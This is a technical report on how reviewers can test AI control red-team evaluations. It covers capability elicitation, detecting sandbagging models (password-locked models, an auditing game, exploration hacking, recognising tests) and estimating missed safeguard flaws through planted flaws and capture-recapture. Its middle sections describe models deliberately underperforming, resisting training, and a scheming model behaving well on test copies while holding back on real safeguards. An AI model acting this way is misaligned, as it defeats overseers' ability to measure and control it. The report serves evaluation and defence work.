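When there are few tasks, it is hard to guarantee that the training tasks match the test tasks. Clymer imagines a developer randomly splitting ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is collusion between copies of the model, and the model does badly at it. The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, because the weakness may be specific to collusion and training on the other tasks may not have affected it. Training on human demonstrations creates a less obvious mismatch. The model continues a person's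 text in training but its own text in the test, and it may behave differently when it recognises its own writing. Clymer suggests mixing human passages into the model's text at irregular points.

The scoring fails when people can neither demonstrate the best attack nor recognise it. People can partly make up for this by taking longer than the model, for example by spending a week preparing or judging something it does in five minutes. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a score, needs no demonstrations, but the model may never find a rare strategy among the many it could try. Even with good scoring, a few expensive demonstrations may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. Some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, are also hard to train directly.

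Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and accepts that companies will simplify for now, as long as others can follow the simplifications. That seems a fair standard for reviewers to adopt. Saying that it used a helpful-only model is only the start of a developer's argument that the model was used at its full ability. The developer should also say which of the claims it relies on and what evidence it has for each.

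### When training teaches a new skill

Fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model, by teaching it a skill it didn't have. Clymer notes that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt. That would be little evidence of what GPT-2 could do before fine-tuning. Like counting attacks that only gifted humans could carry out, this mistake is safe but can lead developers to take precautions they don't need.

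Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to tell eliciting from teaching. They train a model on n examples and record its error on each one before training on it. From the total they subtract the error that the finished model would make on n new examples:

excess description length = total error during training − n × average error of the finished model

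The result is the amount of generally useful information, in bits, that the model took from the examples. This amount is about zero if the answers in the training data are random, however long the training lasts.

Eliciting a skill takes little information from examples. A model that can already do a task several ways may need only one example to learn which way the tester wants. Teaching a new skill takes more, because the examples have to cover every part of it. If a skill has 50 separate parts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all.

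These are toy models, but experiments point to the same conclusion. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock much of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap.

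A reviewer can ask for the attack's success rate after different amounts of training. If 40 examples raise it from 3% to 15% and the next thousand add little, the model probably had the skill already. If the rate stays at 3% for hundreds of examples and then climbs, that suggests the training taught the model the skill. An early jump can also occur because models learn the required answer format very quickly, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

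Keeping training and test tasks separate guards against the most basic kind of overstated score, where the model, or the team tuning its prompts, has learned the answers. UK AISI already kept the two apart in 2024, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends three sets. Evaluators explore freely on 2 to 5 tasks, tune their methods on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at them until the tuning is over.

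NAAIMES wrote this rule for automated tests of ability and explicitly excludes red-teaming, but the rule also works well there, though its percentages may not. A red team with 40 attack tasks would have about 10 left for its final score, so each task would change that score by ten percentage points.

No split between training and test tasks can catch a general skill that the model learned in training and carried over to new tasks. Making the test tasks less like the training tasks reduces this risk, but it brings back Clymer's worry that the weakness will survive in the test. Training only on the model's own successes, as Wei and colleagues did, is a good compromise, because the model has already managed everything in the examples at least once.

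### What a reviewer can check over an API

A reviewer with API-only access should first try to reproduce a few of the developer's published scores. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with rounded-off weights or a shorter memory for text, and that overall results may not reveal the change. If the reviewer's scores differ greatly from the published ones, the reviewer needs to find out why before putting much weight on any other test. The reviewer should also ask whether the API offers the helpful-only model that the red team used. If it offers only the public version, refusals may hide much of what the model can do.

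The next step is to try to beat the red team's results on a sample of its tasks. Over an API, a reviewer can rewrite prompts, add worked examples, raise the reasoning effort, supply a different scaffold, pick the best of several attempts, and plot success against budget. This needn't be expensive. UK AISI's hacking runs averaged about $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five runs on each of 24 tasks would cost roughly $1,200.

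Fine-tuning is the main thing missing. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability, and fine-tuning worked best. For evaluators who can't fine-tune, its summary recommends combining worked examples with prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Not every API allows prefilling, so the reviewer should ask for it when negotiating access.

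If a reviewer gets clearly better results in a week than the red team did in months, the red team used the model well below its full ability, and the developer should run the evaluation again. If the reviewer fails to beat the red team, that is much weaker evidence that the red team used the model's full ability, because the reviewer may have run into the same limits.

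## Could the model have been holding back?

Better prompts, more tools and longer runs may do little if the model isn't trying, and a control red team depends heavily on the untrusted model's effort. People may choose the attack, but the model usually writes the backdoor and the explanation that has to get past the monitor, and picks when to act. If it deliberately does any of these slightly badly, the attack fails and looks like any other failure in the log. A scheming model would have a reason to do this, because a low attack success rate encourages the developer to deploy it under weaker safeguards.

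Sandbagging therefore brings back the question of the model's intentions, which control evaluations were supposed to avoid. The red team needs the model's help to measure the risk, so trusting a pass means assuming that the model tried its hardest when the red team told it to attack. Asking the model whether it tried can't confirm that assumption.

### Models with a hidden ability

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows what is hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by building models whose hidden abilities are known. A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure what the model can do, then try to bring out the same ability without the password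 and see how close they get.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express the result as a fraction:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 30% without the password, 80% with it and 70% after some training, the training has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or four-fifths. A reviewer can use this fraction to grade an elicitation method before relying on it.

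In the 2024 experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the model's hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, by fine-tuning on a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked performance on others. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, the model stayed below its full ability no matter how many it saw. The researchers warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations. A control red team could easily face this problem.

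### The auditing game

Outside auditors don't have a password, may know little about how the developer trained the model, and have limited time. In December 2025, UK AISI researchers and colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a game that imitated these conditions (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One group of three or four people built five models, two of which were sandbagging. A second group of about the same size, the auditors, had to work out which. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. They also had to support their accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

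The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking and noughts and crosses. The builders gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make honest models look suspicious.

In the first stage, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. In the second stage, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average.

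| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

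The auditors probably exaggerated some of these figures, because the rules rewarded confidence. Even so, it is alarming that after the first stage they called Cedar, which was sandbagging, "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar made the kind of mistakes that a genuinely weaker model makes, so its transcripts contained nothing odd. Prompting didn't expose it either, since some honest models gained more from prompting than Cedar did, even when the prompts were unrelated to the task. The auditors also mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for sandbagging. The builders had padded a small model with layers that did nothing, and the auditors thought it was a bigger model.

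One method did point to Cedar in the first stage. The auditors had trained probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to change their minds.

Training worked much better. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. During the game, the auditors fine-tuned each model they had time for on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors missed Oak because they ran out of time before training it on the hacking exercises, and training on other tasks had no effect on its hacking. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about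 35 percentage points.

Training also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and an honest model the auditors used for comparison gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Even Oak's jump was misleading, because the password unlocked only 13 points. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

A developer can choose which success rate to use in a control evaluation without knowing whether the model was holding back. Suppose training raises the red team's success rate from 3% to 12%. The model may have been sandbagging, the original prompts may have been poor, or the training may have taught it something new. The developer should use 12% in every case, though this could overstate the danger if the skill is new. Detecting sandbagging is still useful, partly because a sandbagging model might be deceptive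 in other ways too, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

The game's results also matter for the helpful-only models that red teams commonly use. When the auditors trained the models not to refuse harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model recovered any of its hidden performance. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the tests. This is another reason to ask which dangerous tasks a developer included in its helpful-only training.

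Taylor and colleagues list several limits of their study. The builders trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't have to reason about when or how to do it. A model that had to work this out might leave traces in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist elicitation. The tests had clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. The study also had only ten models, across a trial game and the final one, and a single team of auditors, so it can't provide an error rate. In the trial game, which used simpler models, the auditors accused no honest model and caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, so such methods can evidently catch clumsy sandbagging.

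### Training without a perfect demonstration

Correct solutions to maths problems are easy to find, but a red team that wants to demonstrate an attack on new safeguards may have only its own best attempt. If the model held back in that attempt, the demonstration is poor.

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained capable models to sandbag on competition maths, graduate-level science and programming problems, then tried to recover the lost performance using only weaker AI models as supervisors. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the supervisor's answers, was enough when the supervisor was moderately weaker than the model, but had to be followed by reinforcement learning when the supervisor was much weaker.

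Neither method was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning nearly always led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing better work. Ryd and colleagues explain that even weak demonstrations break the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning can then bring out the rest of the ability. A red team's scoring can be harder to fool than a weak supervisor's opinion of an essay or a proof, because the red team usually knows which backdoor the model planted and whether the monitor flagged it.

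The combined method fails if the model can tell training from deployment, because it can then work hard in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. For a red team, the attacks that count towards the result take the place of deployment, so they should use the same prompts, tools and surroundings as the training. The red team could also mix fresh attack tasks into the training and count those, so that a model that works hard whenever it thinks it is in training would reveal what it can do. A red team needs the model's full effort only during the measurement, unlike a developer that wants the model to do honest work for months.

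A model might also hold back during the training itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that succeeds when the model attempts a task, so if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to strengthen. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, April 2026) showed that models can learn to resist training this way. On a coding test, the original model passed about 65% of the checks. The altered model passed about 20% when it was holding back, and reinforcement learning left the most strongly altered version near that level. On biology questions, another altered model got worse during training, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

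Supervised fine-tuning recovered the ability in both cases, after about 100 training steps on the coding test and 10 on the biology questions. It works here because demonstrations show the model what to do, so training doesn't have to wait for the model to make a good attempt. The biology demonstrations were full, correct examples, which a red team may not have, but the coding demonstrations came from a smaller model, after the researchers had filtered out its poor answers.

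A reviewer shouldn't accept a flat reinforcement-learning curve as proof that the model can't do better. The developer should first fine-tune the model on demonstrations and should also award partial credit, since Jang and colleagues found that models resisted less successfully when a task had many separate checks. An attack could earn credit for getting code accepted, avoiding the monitor and causing the intended harm.

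These experiments used models with 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and a single reinforcement-learning method. The altered models also reasoned openly about underperforming. Jang and colleagues then tested 12 unaltered frontier models, which could read files about their supposed training before answering virology questions. An AI judge classified 18% to 23% of the runs as deliberate resistance to training, depending on how much the files explained, and the same few models had the highest rates throughout. Many of the others reasoned about the training but didn't act on it. Resistance was rare when the researchers put minimal information directly in the prompt. They conclude that current models lack a natural inclination to resist, but 18% seems high for that conclusion, even in an artificial setting.

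### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might show sandbagging that isn't visible in its answers. Several studies from the second half of 2026 found clear signals, though mostly under conditions a reviewer won't have.

In August, Tan and colleagues built sandbagging versions of three small models and looked for where each model's computation differed between honest and sandbagging answers. They used four methods to make the models sandbag. For three of the methods, changing the activity at a single layer restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. No single-layer change worked for the fourth, which involved a password. The researchers restored that ability too, but only by using the model's internal record of the password.

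Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, found a similar signal in four larger open models. They studied attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, and sorted them into groups that tend to be active together. When the models sandbagged, the connections within these groups weakened in all 16 combinations of model and sorting method. The changes were small, but each was larger than any that came from rewording the honest prompt. Switching off the most affected heads recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

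Both methods start by comparing the same model when it is honest and when it is sandbagging. Researchers who installed the fault can do this, but a reviewer with a suspicious model does not know when it is honest. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) comes closer to a real audit. Its method flagged a sandbagging model from its internal activity on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so nobody had to read large numbers of answers. But this result comes from one model with a very broad fault, on a type of question that a reviewer could easily anticipate.

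Adding a little random noise to a model's weights may disrupt sandbagging before it damages the model's ability, but results have been mixed. Jang and colleagues found that noise temporarily raised the scores of their altered models. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best score under noise averaged 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't. The increases on the two kinds of task overlapped too much for an auditor to rely on the difference.

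### Recognising a test

To hold back only in tests, a model has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Those models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have successors, which probably do better still.

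Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers couldn't check. A model that sandbags on a coding test could also hide its ability to recognise tests.

Newer models also mention being tested more often without prompting. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. METR's doubts about Anthropic's transcripts extended beyond such remarks, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

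But a model can recognise a test without acting on it. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that voiced awareness of being tested had a limited effect on behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Anthropic says its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. This result gives some reassurance about obvious sandbagging, but Cedar's transcripts would have passed the same kind of check.

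A red team has to tell the model to attack, so it can't do much to hide the fact that it is running a test. It can do more to stop the model from distinguishing training from the attacks that count, and a reviewer should check whether it has. The reviewer could show the model samples of both and ask it to sort them, as Li and colleagues did. A high score would be a reason to redesign the exercise, but a low score would be weaker evidence that the model can't distinguish them, since it could be sorting them badly on purpose.

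### Are trained-in faults too easy to remove?

Nearly all the encouraging results on training away sandbagging come from models that researchers taught or told to sandbag. A model that developed the habit itself, in pursuit of its own goals, might be harder to train out of it. It could also understand the purpose of the training and comply only while being trained. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility, and nobody has yet tested these methods on a capable model known to have started sandbagging on its own.

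Some evidence suggests that artificial sandbagging is fragile. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes models that sandbagged because their instructions told them to. Training restored their performance only by making them worse at following those instructions, not by giving them an aversion to sandbagging. The researchers also had trouble training models to sandbag in a way that survived even weak countermeasures.

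The objection casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures. If a method can't remove an artificial fault, there is little reason to trust it against a natural one, so the poor results for prompting, training against refusals and reinforcement learning alone are still evidence against those methods. The success of fine-tuning on a single demonstration is less certain to carry over to natural faults. It still shows that fine-tuning is a sensible minimum, and a developer that skips it has left out the best method available.

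Natural sandbagging may be easier to detect than Cedar's, even if it is harder to remove. A model that has to decide for itself when to underperform may need to reason about it, and a monitor might catch that reasoning. Cedar never had to reason about when to underperform. A reviewer should therefore assess detection and removal separately.

### What each kind of access can settle

A reviewer with fine-tuning access to the red team's model can do the most useful test directly:

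1. Try the training method on a model with a known hidden ability and calculate the recovery. UK AISI has published the models from its game, which are suitable for practice. A method that recovers only half of a known ability isn't ready for an unknown one.
2. Get demonstrations of successful attacks from people or from another model, so that they don't depend on the suspect model's effort. Cover every attack family, because a model may hold back on only one, as Oak did.
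3. Fine-tune on the demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning with partial credit. Mix in fresh attack tasks that look the same as the training tasks.
4. Give an honest model the same training, to see how much of the gain is ordinary improvement.
5. Repeat the red team's best attacks with the trained model and report the highest success rate.

The reviewer should start with attacks that take many steps and use tools, because most attacks in a control evaluation are of this kind. The auditors in the game left such tasks until last and missed Oak. If the success rate barely changes after all five steps, the reviewer can rule out sandbagging that this training would remove. The model could still be resisting the training, or be capable of attacks that nobody has demonstrated.

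On-site access lets the reviewer examine the model's internal activity and the developer's training records. Probes and similar methods are worth running as a second check. If they detect signs of sandbagging on the attack tasks, the reviewer should ask for more training on those tasks. If they find nothing, that is only weak evidence against sandbagging, because nobody knows how often they would miss a sandbagging model. The training records may be more informative. If the model improved on harmless tasks during reinforcement learning but not on similar attack tasks, the developer should explain why.

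A reviewer with only API access can't determine whether the model was holding back. Different prompts may expose clumsy sandbagging, but no set of poor scores can show that the model was trying. The auditors who recommended deploying Cedar had more than API access, since they could look inside the model as well as prompt it. The AI Security Institute notes that the more promising methods for detecting sandbagging need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

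The reviewer should therefore ask the developer to run the five steps in front of an outside witness. The witness should agree the training plan in advance, choose some of the demonstrations and the fresh attack tasks, and see the full logs, including any abandoned runs. The developer can then offer the trained model over the API, so the reviewer can attack the safeguards with it without holding its weights. If the developer won't allow a witness, another outside body with fine-tuning access could repeat the training and compare the results. If the developer refuses both, the reviewer should record that nobody outside the company has checked whether the model was holding back.

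## Measuring how much the red team finds

A red team can use the model at its full ability and still never think of the best attack. In the earlier example, an incomplete search accounted for 5 of the 17 missing percentage points.

A reviewer can estimate what the red team missed in two ways. The reviewer can hide flaws in a copy of the safeguards and count how many the team finds, much as the auditing game tested auditors on models whose faults the builders already knew. The reviewer can also have two teams attack the same safeguards separately and compare the flaws they find.

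### Planting known flaws

A planted weakness is a known flaw that someone puts into a test copy of the safeguards. It could be a kind of file that the monitor never reads, or a permission that is too broad. The red team attacks the copy as it would attack the real safeguards, without being told about the flaw. Software engineers used the same method in the 1970s, adding known bugs to a program to see how many its testers caught. They borrowed it from an air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert.

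The reviewer should design the flaws, or at least choose them from a long list, and leave a sealed record of them with a third party before the first attack. An engineer at the developer who has no contact with the red team can install the flaws in copies of the system. These copies must be separate from anything in real use, and some should have no planted flaw, so the team can't assume there is always something to find.

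Each copy should have only one flaw. A team that finds one of several flaws may stop looking, and having several makes the team look better than it is. If a campaign has a 60% chance of finding any particular flaw, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one of three. After repairs there may be only one flaw left, so the test should measure how often the team finds a single flaw.

Kaur calls this kind of test a positive control, and notes that AI companies routinely build suitable test models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that rate, a reviewer can't judge how much weight to give a red team's failure to find anything.

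### What a clean campaign is worth

The calculation needs two rates:

- q1 is the chance that a campaign finds a break in the safeguards when one exists.
- q0 is the chance that a campaign reports a break when none exists.

A campaign is clean if it reports no break. If there is a real flaw, the chance that one campaign comes back clean is 1 − q1, and if there isn't, the chance is 1 − q0. For n independent campaigns that all come back clean, Kaur gives the likelihood ratio

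likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]ⁿ

The reviewer multiplies this ratio by the odds of a flaw they would have given before the campaigns. The clean results should barely change anyone's mind if the ratio is near 1, but they are strong evidence against a flaw if it is near 0.

Suppose the reviewer prepares ten copies with one flaw each, and the red team attacks each copy in a fresh campaign and finds six of the flaws. The best estimate of q1 is then 0.6, but with only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. For comparison, a literature review cited in El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average.

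The team then runs three campaigns against the real safeguards and reports no breaks. Assuming for now that it never reports a false break (q0 = 0), the likelihood ratio is 0.4³, or 0.064. A reviewer who started with even odds that the safeguards had a flaw would now put the odds at 0.064 to 1, or about a 6% chance. At the low end of the interval, the chance is 29%.

| Chance that a real flaw remains | q1 = 0.26 | q1 = 0.6 | q1 = 0.88 |
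|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 clean campaign | 43% | 29% | 11% |
| After 3 | 29% | 6% | 0.2% |
| After 6 | 14% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

A developer will naturally quote the middle column, but the reviewer should also ask for the left-hand one, because the results from the planted flaws don't rule it out. Planting more flaws narrows the range slowly. If the team found 24 of 40, the interval would still run from about 0.43 to 0.75. Even finding ten out of ten is compatible with a q1 of 0.69.

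How many clean campaigns are enough depends on how much worse it is to approve unsafe safeguards than to cause an unnecessary delay. If it is 100 times as bad and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. That takes six clean campaigns if q1 is 0.6 and sixteen if it is 0.26. Few developers would run sixteen, so a weak red team usually needs to get better at finding flaws before more campaigns are worth running.

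### Why a campaign is one trial

The n in the formula counts whole campaigns rather than individual attempts, because the formula multiplies the chances of failure together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. A hundred attempts based on the same wrong idea of how the monitor works all fail for the same reason.

Miscounting trials can produce absurd results. If each of the three clean campaigns contained 100 attempts and the developer entered 300 trials at a q1 of 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be about 1 in 10¹¹⁹. That number is obviously wrong, but the same mistake with a lower rate per attempt could produce a believable one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding the flaw, 300 independent failures would leave about a 5% chance that the flaw exists.

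If one team attacks a single copy with ten planted flaws and finds six, 0.6 is a fair estimate of the share it finds, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.88 is too narrow because all ten results depend on the same people in the same few weeks. Running a separate campaign for each flaw would reduce this dependence but may cost too much. A reasonable compromise is to run five campaigns, each on a copy with two flaws in unrelated parts of the safeguards, and to tell the attackers to keep looking after they find the first flaw.

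Even separate campaigns can fail for the same reason. Suppose the team finds two-thirds of possible flaws 90% of the time and never finds the remaining third, because it lacks some skill they require. Its average detection rate is still 0.6, but three clean campaigns now leave a 25% chance of a flaw instead of 6%, and further campaigns would barely lower it. The reviewer should look at which planted flaws the team missed. If all four missed flaws were of one kind, the team has a gap in its skills, and repeating the campaign with the same people won't close it.

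### False alarms and starting odds

In the example, q0, the rate at which the red team reports breaks in sound copies, was zero. A control evaluation can often get close to that, because somebody can rerun a reported attack and see whether it causes the harm. Without such a check, clean campaigns are weaker evidence that there is no flaw. If the team reports breaks in 10% of sound copies, three clean campaigns leave an 8% chance of a flaw. If it reports breaks in 55% of them, the chance is 41%, because the team is then nearly as likely to report nothing when there is a flaw as when there isn't.

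For this reason, Kaur objects to judging a red team by its attack success rate alone. One clean campaign from a team with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1 is stronger evidence than five from a team with the same q1 and a q0 of 0.85. That one campaign is also about as strong as 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts, if one prompt in 1,000 would bring out harm in an unsafe system and one in 2,000 would in an acceptable one.

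The developer and the reviewer need to agree beforehand on what counts as a break. If the red team can report any oddity in the monitor, it will find something in every system, and q0 will be close to one.

Starting from a 50% chance that a flaw remains may also be generous. If every previous campaign found new flaws, a reviewer might be 90% sure that another one remains. Three clean campaigns at a q1 of 0.6 would lower that to 37%. Developers and reviewers will disagree about the starting probability, and measuring the red team can't settle that, so the reviewer should report the result for more than one starting probability.

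### From a detection rate to a number of flaws

Most campaigns against new safeguards aren't clean. When the team does find real flaws, its record on planted ones gives an estimate of how many exist:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found

If the team finds nine real flaws and six of the ten planted ones, the estimated total number of real flaws is 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15. The developer can repair the nine, but about six more probably remain. Using the two ends of the interval for q1 instead of 0.6 gives a range of 10 to 34 real flaws.

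The estimate of remaining flaws is most useful just after a round of repairs, when a developer is likely to feel that the problem is solved. Nine repairs are progress, but they are also evidence that the safeguards had many flaws. A reviewer who expects six more flaws should put the chance that the next round finds another above 50%.

### Are planted flaws too easy?

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the team finds real flaws about as often as planted ones. There is good reason to doubt this, since the test can't include flaws that nobody would think of. Kaur accepts that the validity of a positive control is an assumption.

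If real flaws are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the detection rate for real flaws is 0.3 instead of 0.6. Nine finds then imply 30 real flaws instead of 15, and three campaigns that find nothing leave a 26% chance of a flaw instead of 6%.

The best remedy is to plant flaws that were once real. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from experiments at a NASA centre, where researchers had put real mistakes back into requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software must do. The mistakes were ones that the documents' writers had made or that had come to light later in development. A reviewer could ask the developer to restore flaws that it found and repaired in earlier versions, preferably those that took longest to find. The red team mustn't include anyone who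 worked on the repairs, and the model mustn't have seen the repairs. Even then, the measured q1 will probably be too high, because somebody has already managed to find the restored flaws.

The model may also behave differently on the test copies. Kaur points out that if a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, a rate measured on a known case overstates what the red team can do against the real target. In a control evaluation, a scheming model could do this deliberately, helping the team exploit flaws that look artificial and then holding back on the real safeguards. This would make the red team look strong and the safeguards look sound. To make this harder, the reviewer can have the team attack the real safeguards and the test copies in random order, with nothing in the files or names to tell them apart.

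### Comparing two teams

A reviewer who can't plant flaws can still compare the flaws that two red teams find, using a method from ecology called capture-recapture. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. Similarly, if half of the flaws the second team finds are also on the first team's list, the first team probably found about half of all the flaws.

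Team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, so together they have found 16. Team B found 6 of team A's 12. If it found half of all flaws and not just half of team A's, its 10 flaws imply a total of 20. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version of this estimate corrects for small numbers:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The total number of flaws can be estimated as (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that two red teams found, and m is the number that both found. If the teams found 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, the estimate is 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19. Together they found 16 different flaws, so they have probably missed about three. Adding 1 to m keeps the formula from dividing by zero when the teams found no flaws in common.

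The calculation depends on the teams working independently. If they trained together, read the same papers or use the same untrusted model to suggest attacks, they will tend to find the same flaws.

| | Independent teams | Teams with shared habits |
|---|---|---|
| Found by team A | 12 | 12 |
| Found by team B | 10 | 10 |
| Found by both | 6 | 8 |
| Different flaws found | 16 | 14 |
| Estimated total | About 19 | About 15 |
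| Estimated number missed | About 3 | About 1 |

The similar teams have found fewer flaws between them, yet the estimate makes their search look more complete. The estimate also looks more precise. The usual standard error formula gives a range of roughly 16 to 25 flaws for the independent teams and 14 to 17 for the similar teams. The second range excludes the estimate of 19 that independent teams would have given. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single estimates because intervals contain more information. A reviewer should ask for an interval, but it can't correct for teams that think alike.

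If the teams divide the work between them, the formula gives an overestimate instead. If team A tests the monitor and team B tests the access limits, they may find only two flaws in common, and the formula gives about 47. Overestimating is the safer error, but the result is useless as an estimate.

Both teams also have to attack the same version of the safeguards. Developers like to repair flaws as soon as they hear of them, which is normally good, but if they repair every flaw team A found before team B starts, the lists can't overlap and the formula gives 142.

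Somebody also has to decide when two attacks use the same flaw, and small disagreements can change the estimate a lot. If a strict judge rejected two of the six matches, the estimate would rise from 19 to about 28. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this matching problem and the lack of independence as the two reasons why the method doesn't work for weaknesses found by fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. In the NASA experiments, two people merged the inspectors' lists so that one mistake with two descriptions counted once. For a red team, an outsider should write the matching rule before seeing either list.

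### How accurate the comparison has been

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on cases where they knew the true number of defects, and most of the estimates were too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors looking for 30 defects, with 48 combinations of skill and difficulty and 1,000 inspections for each combination. They compared six estimators and recommended Chapman's for two inspectors.

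It did well when all the defects were equally easy to find and badly when some were much harder than others. In one set of simulations, two skilled inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Typical error of Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10 | 27% too low |
| 20 | 53% too low |
| 30 | 73% too low |

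With 20 hard defects, the two inspectors would find about 12 defects on average, and the typical estimate of the total was 14. That result would suggest that the inspection was nearly finished, although about 18 defects remained. The estimate is low because both inspectors find the easy defects, which raises the overlap between their findings just as shared habits do. When the hard defects were only slightly harder to find than the easy ones, the same inspectors' estimates were typically about 10% too low.

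The estimates were no better with real inspectors. Using pairs of inspectors from the NASA experiments, Briand and colleagues found that three of the standard estimators were typically 36% to 52% too low. The simple fish-in-a-lake calculation was 45% too low. With three inspectors, the same estimators were still 28% to 34% too low. One other estimator came closer on average but was sometimes far too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions.

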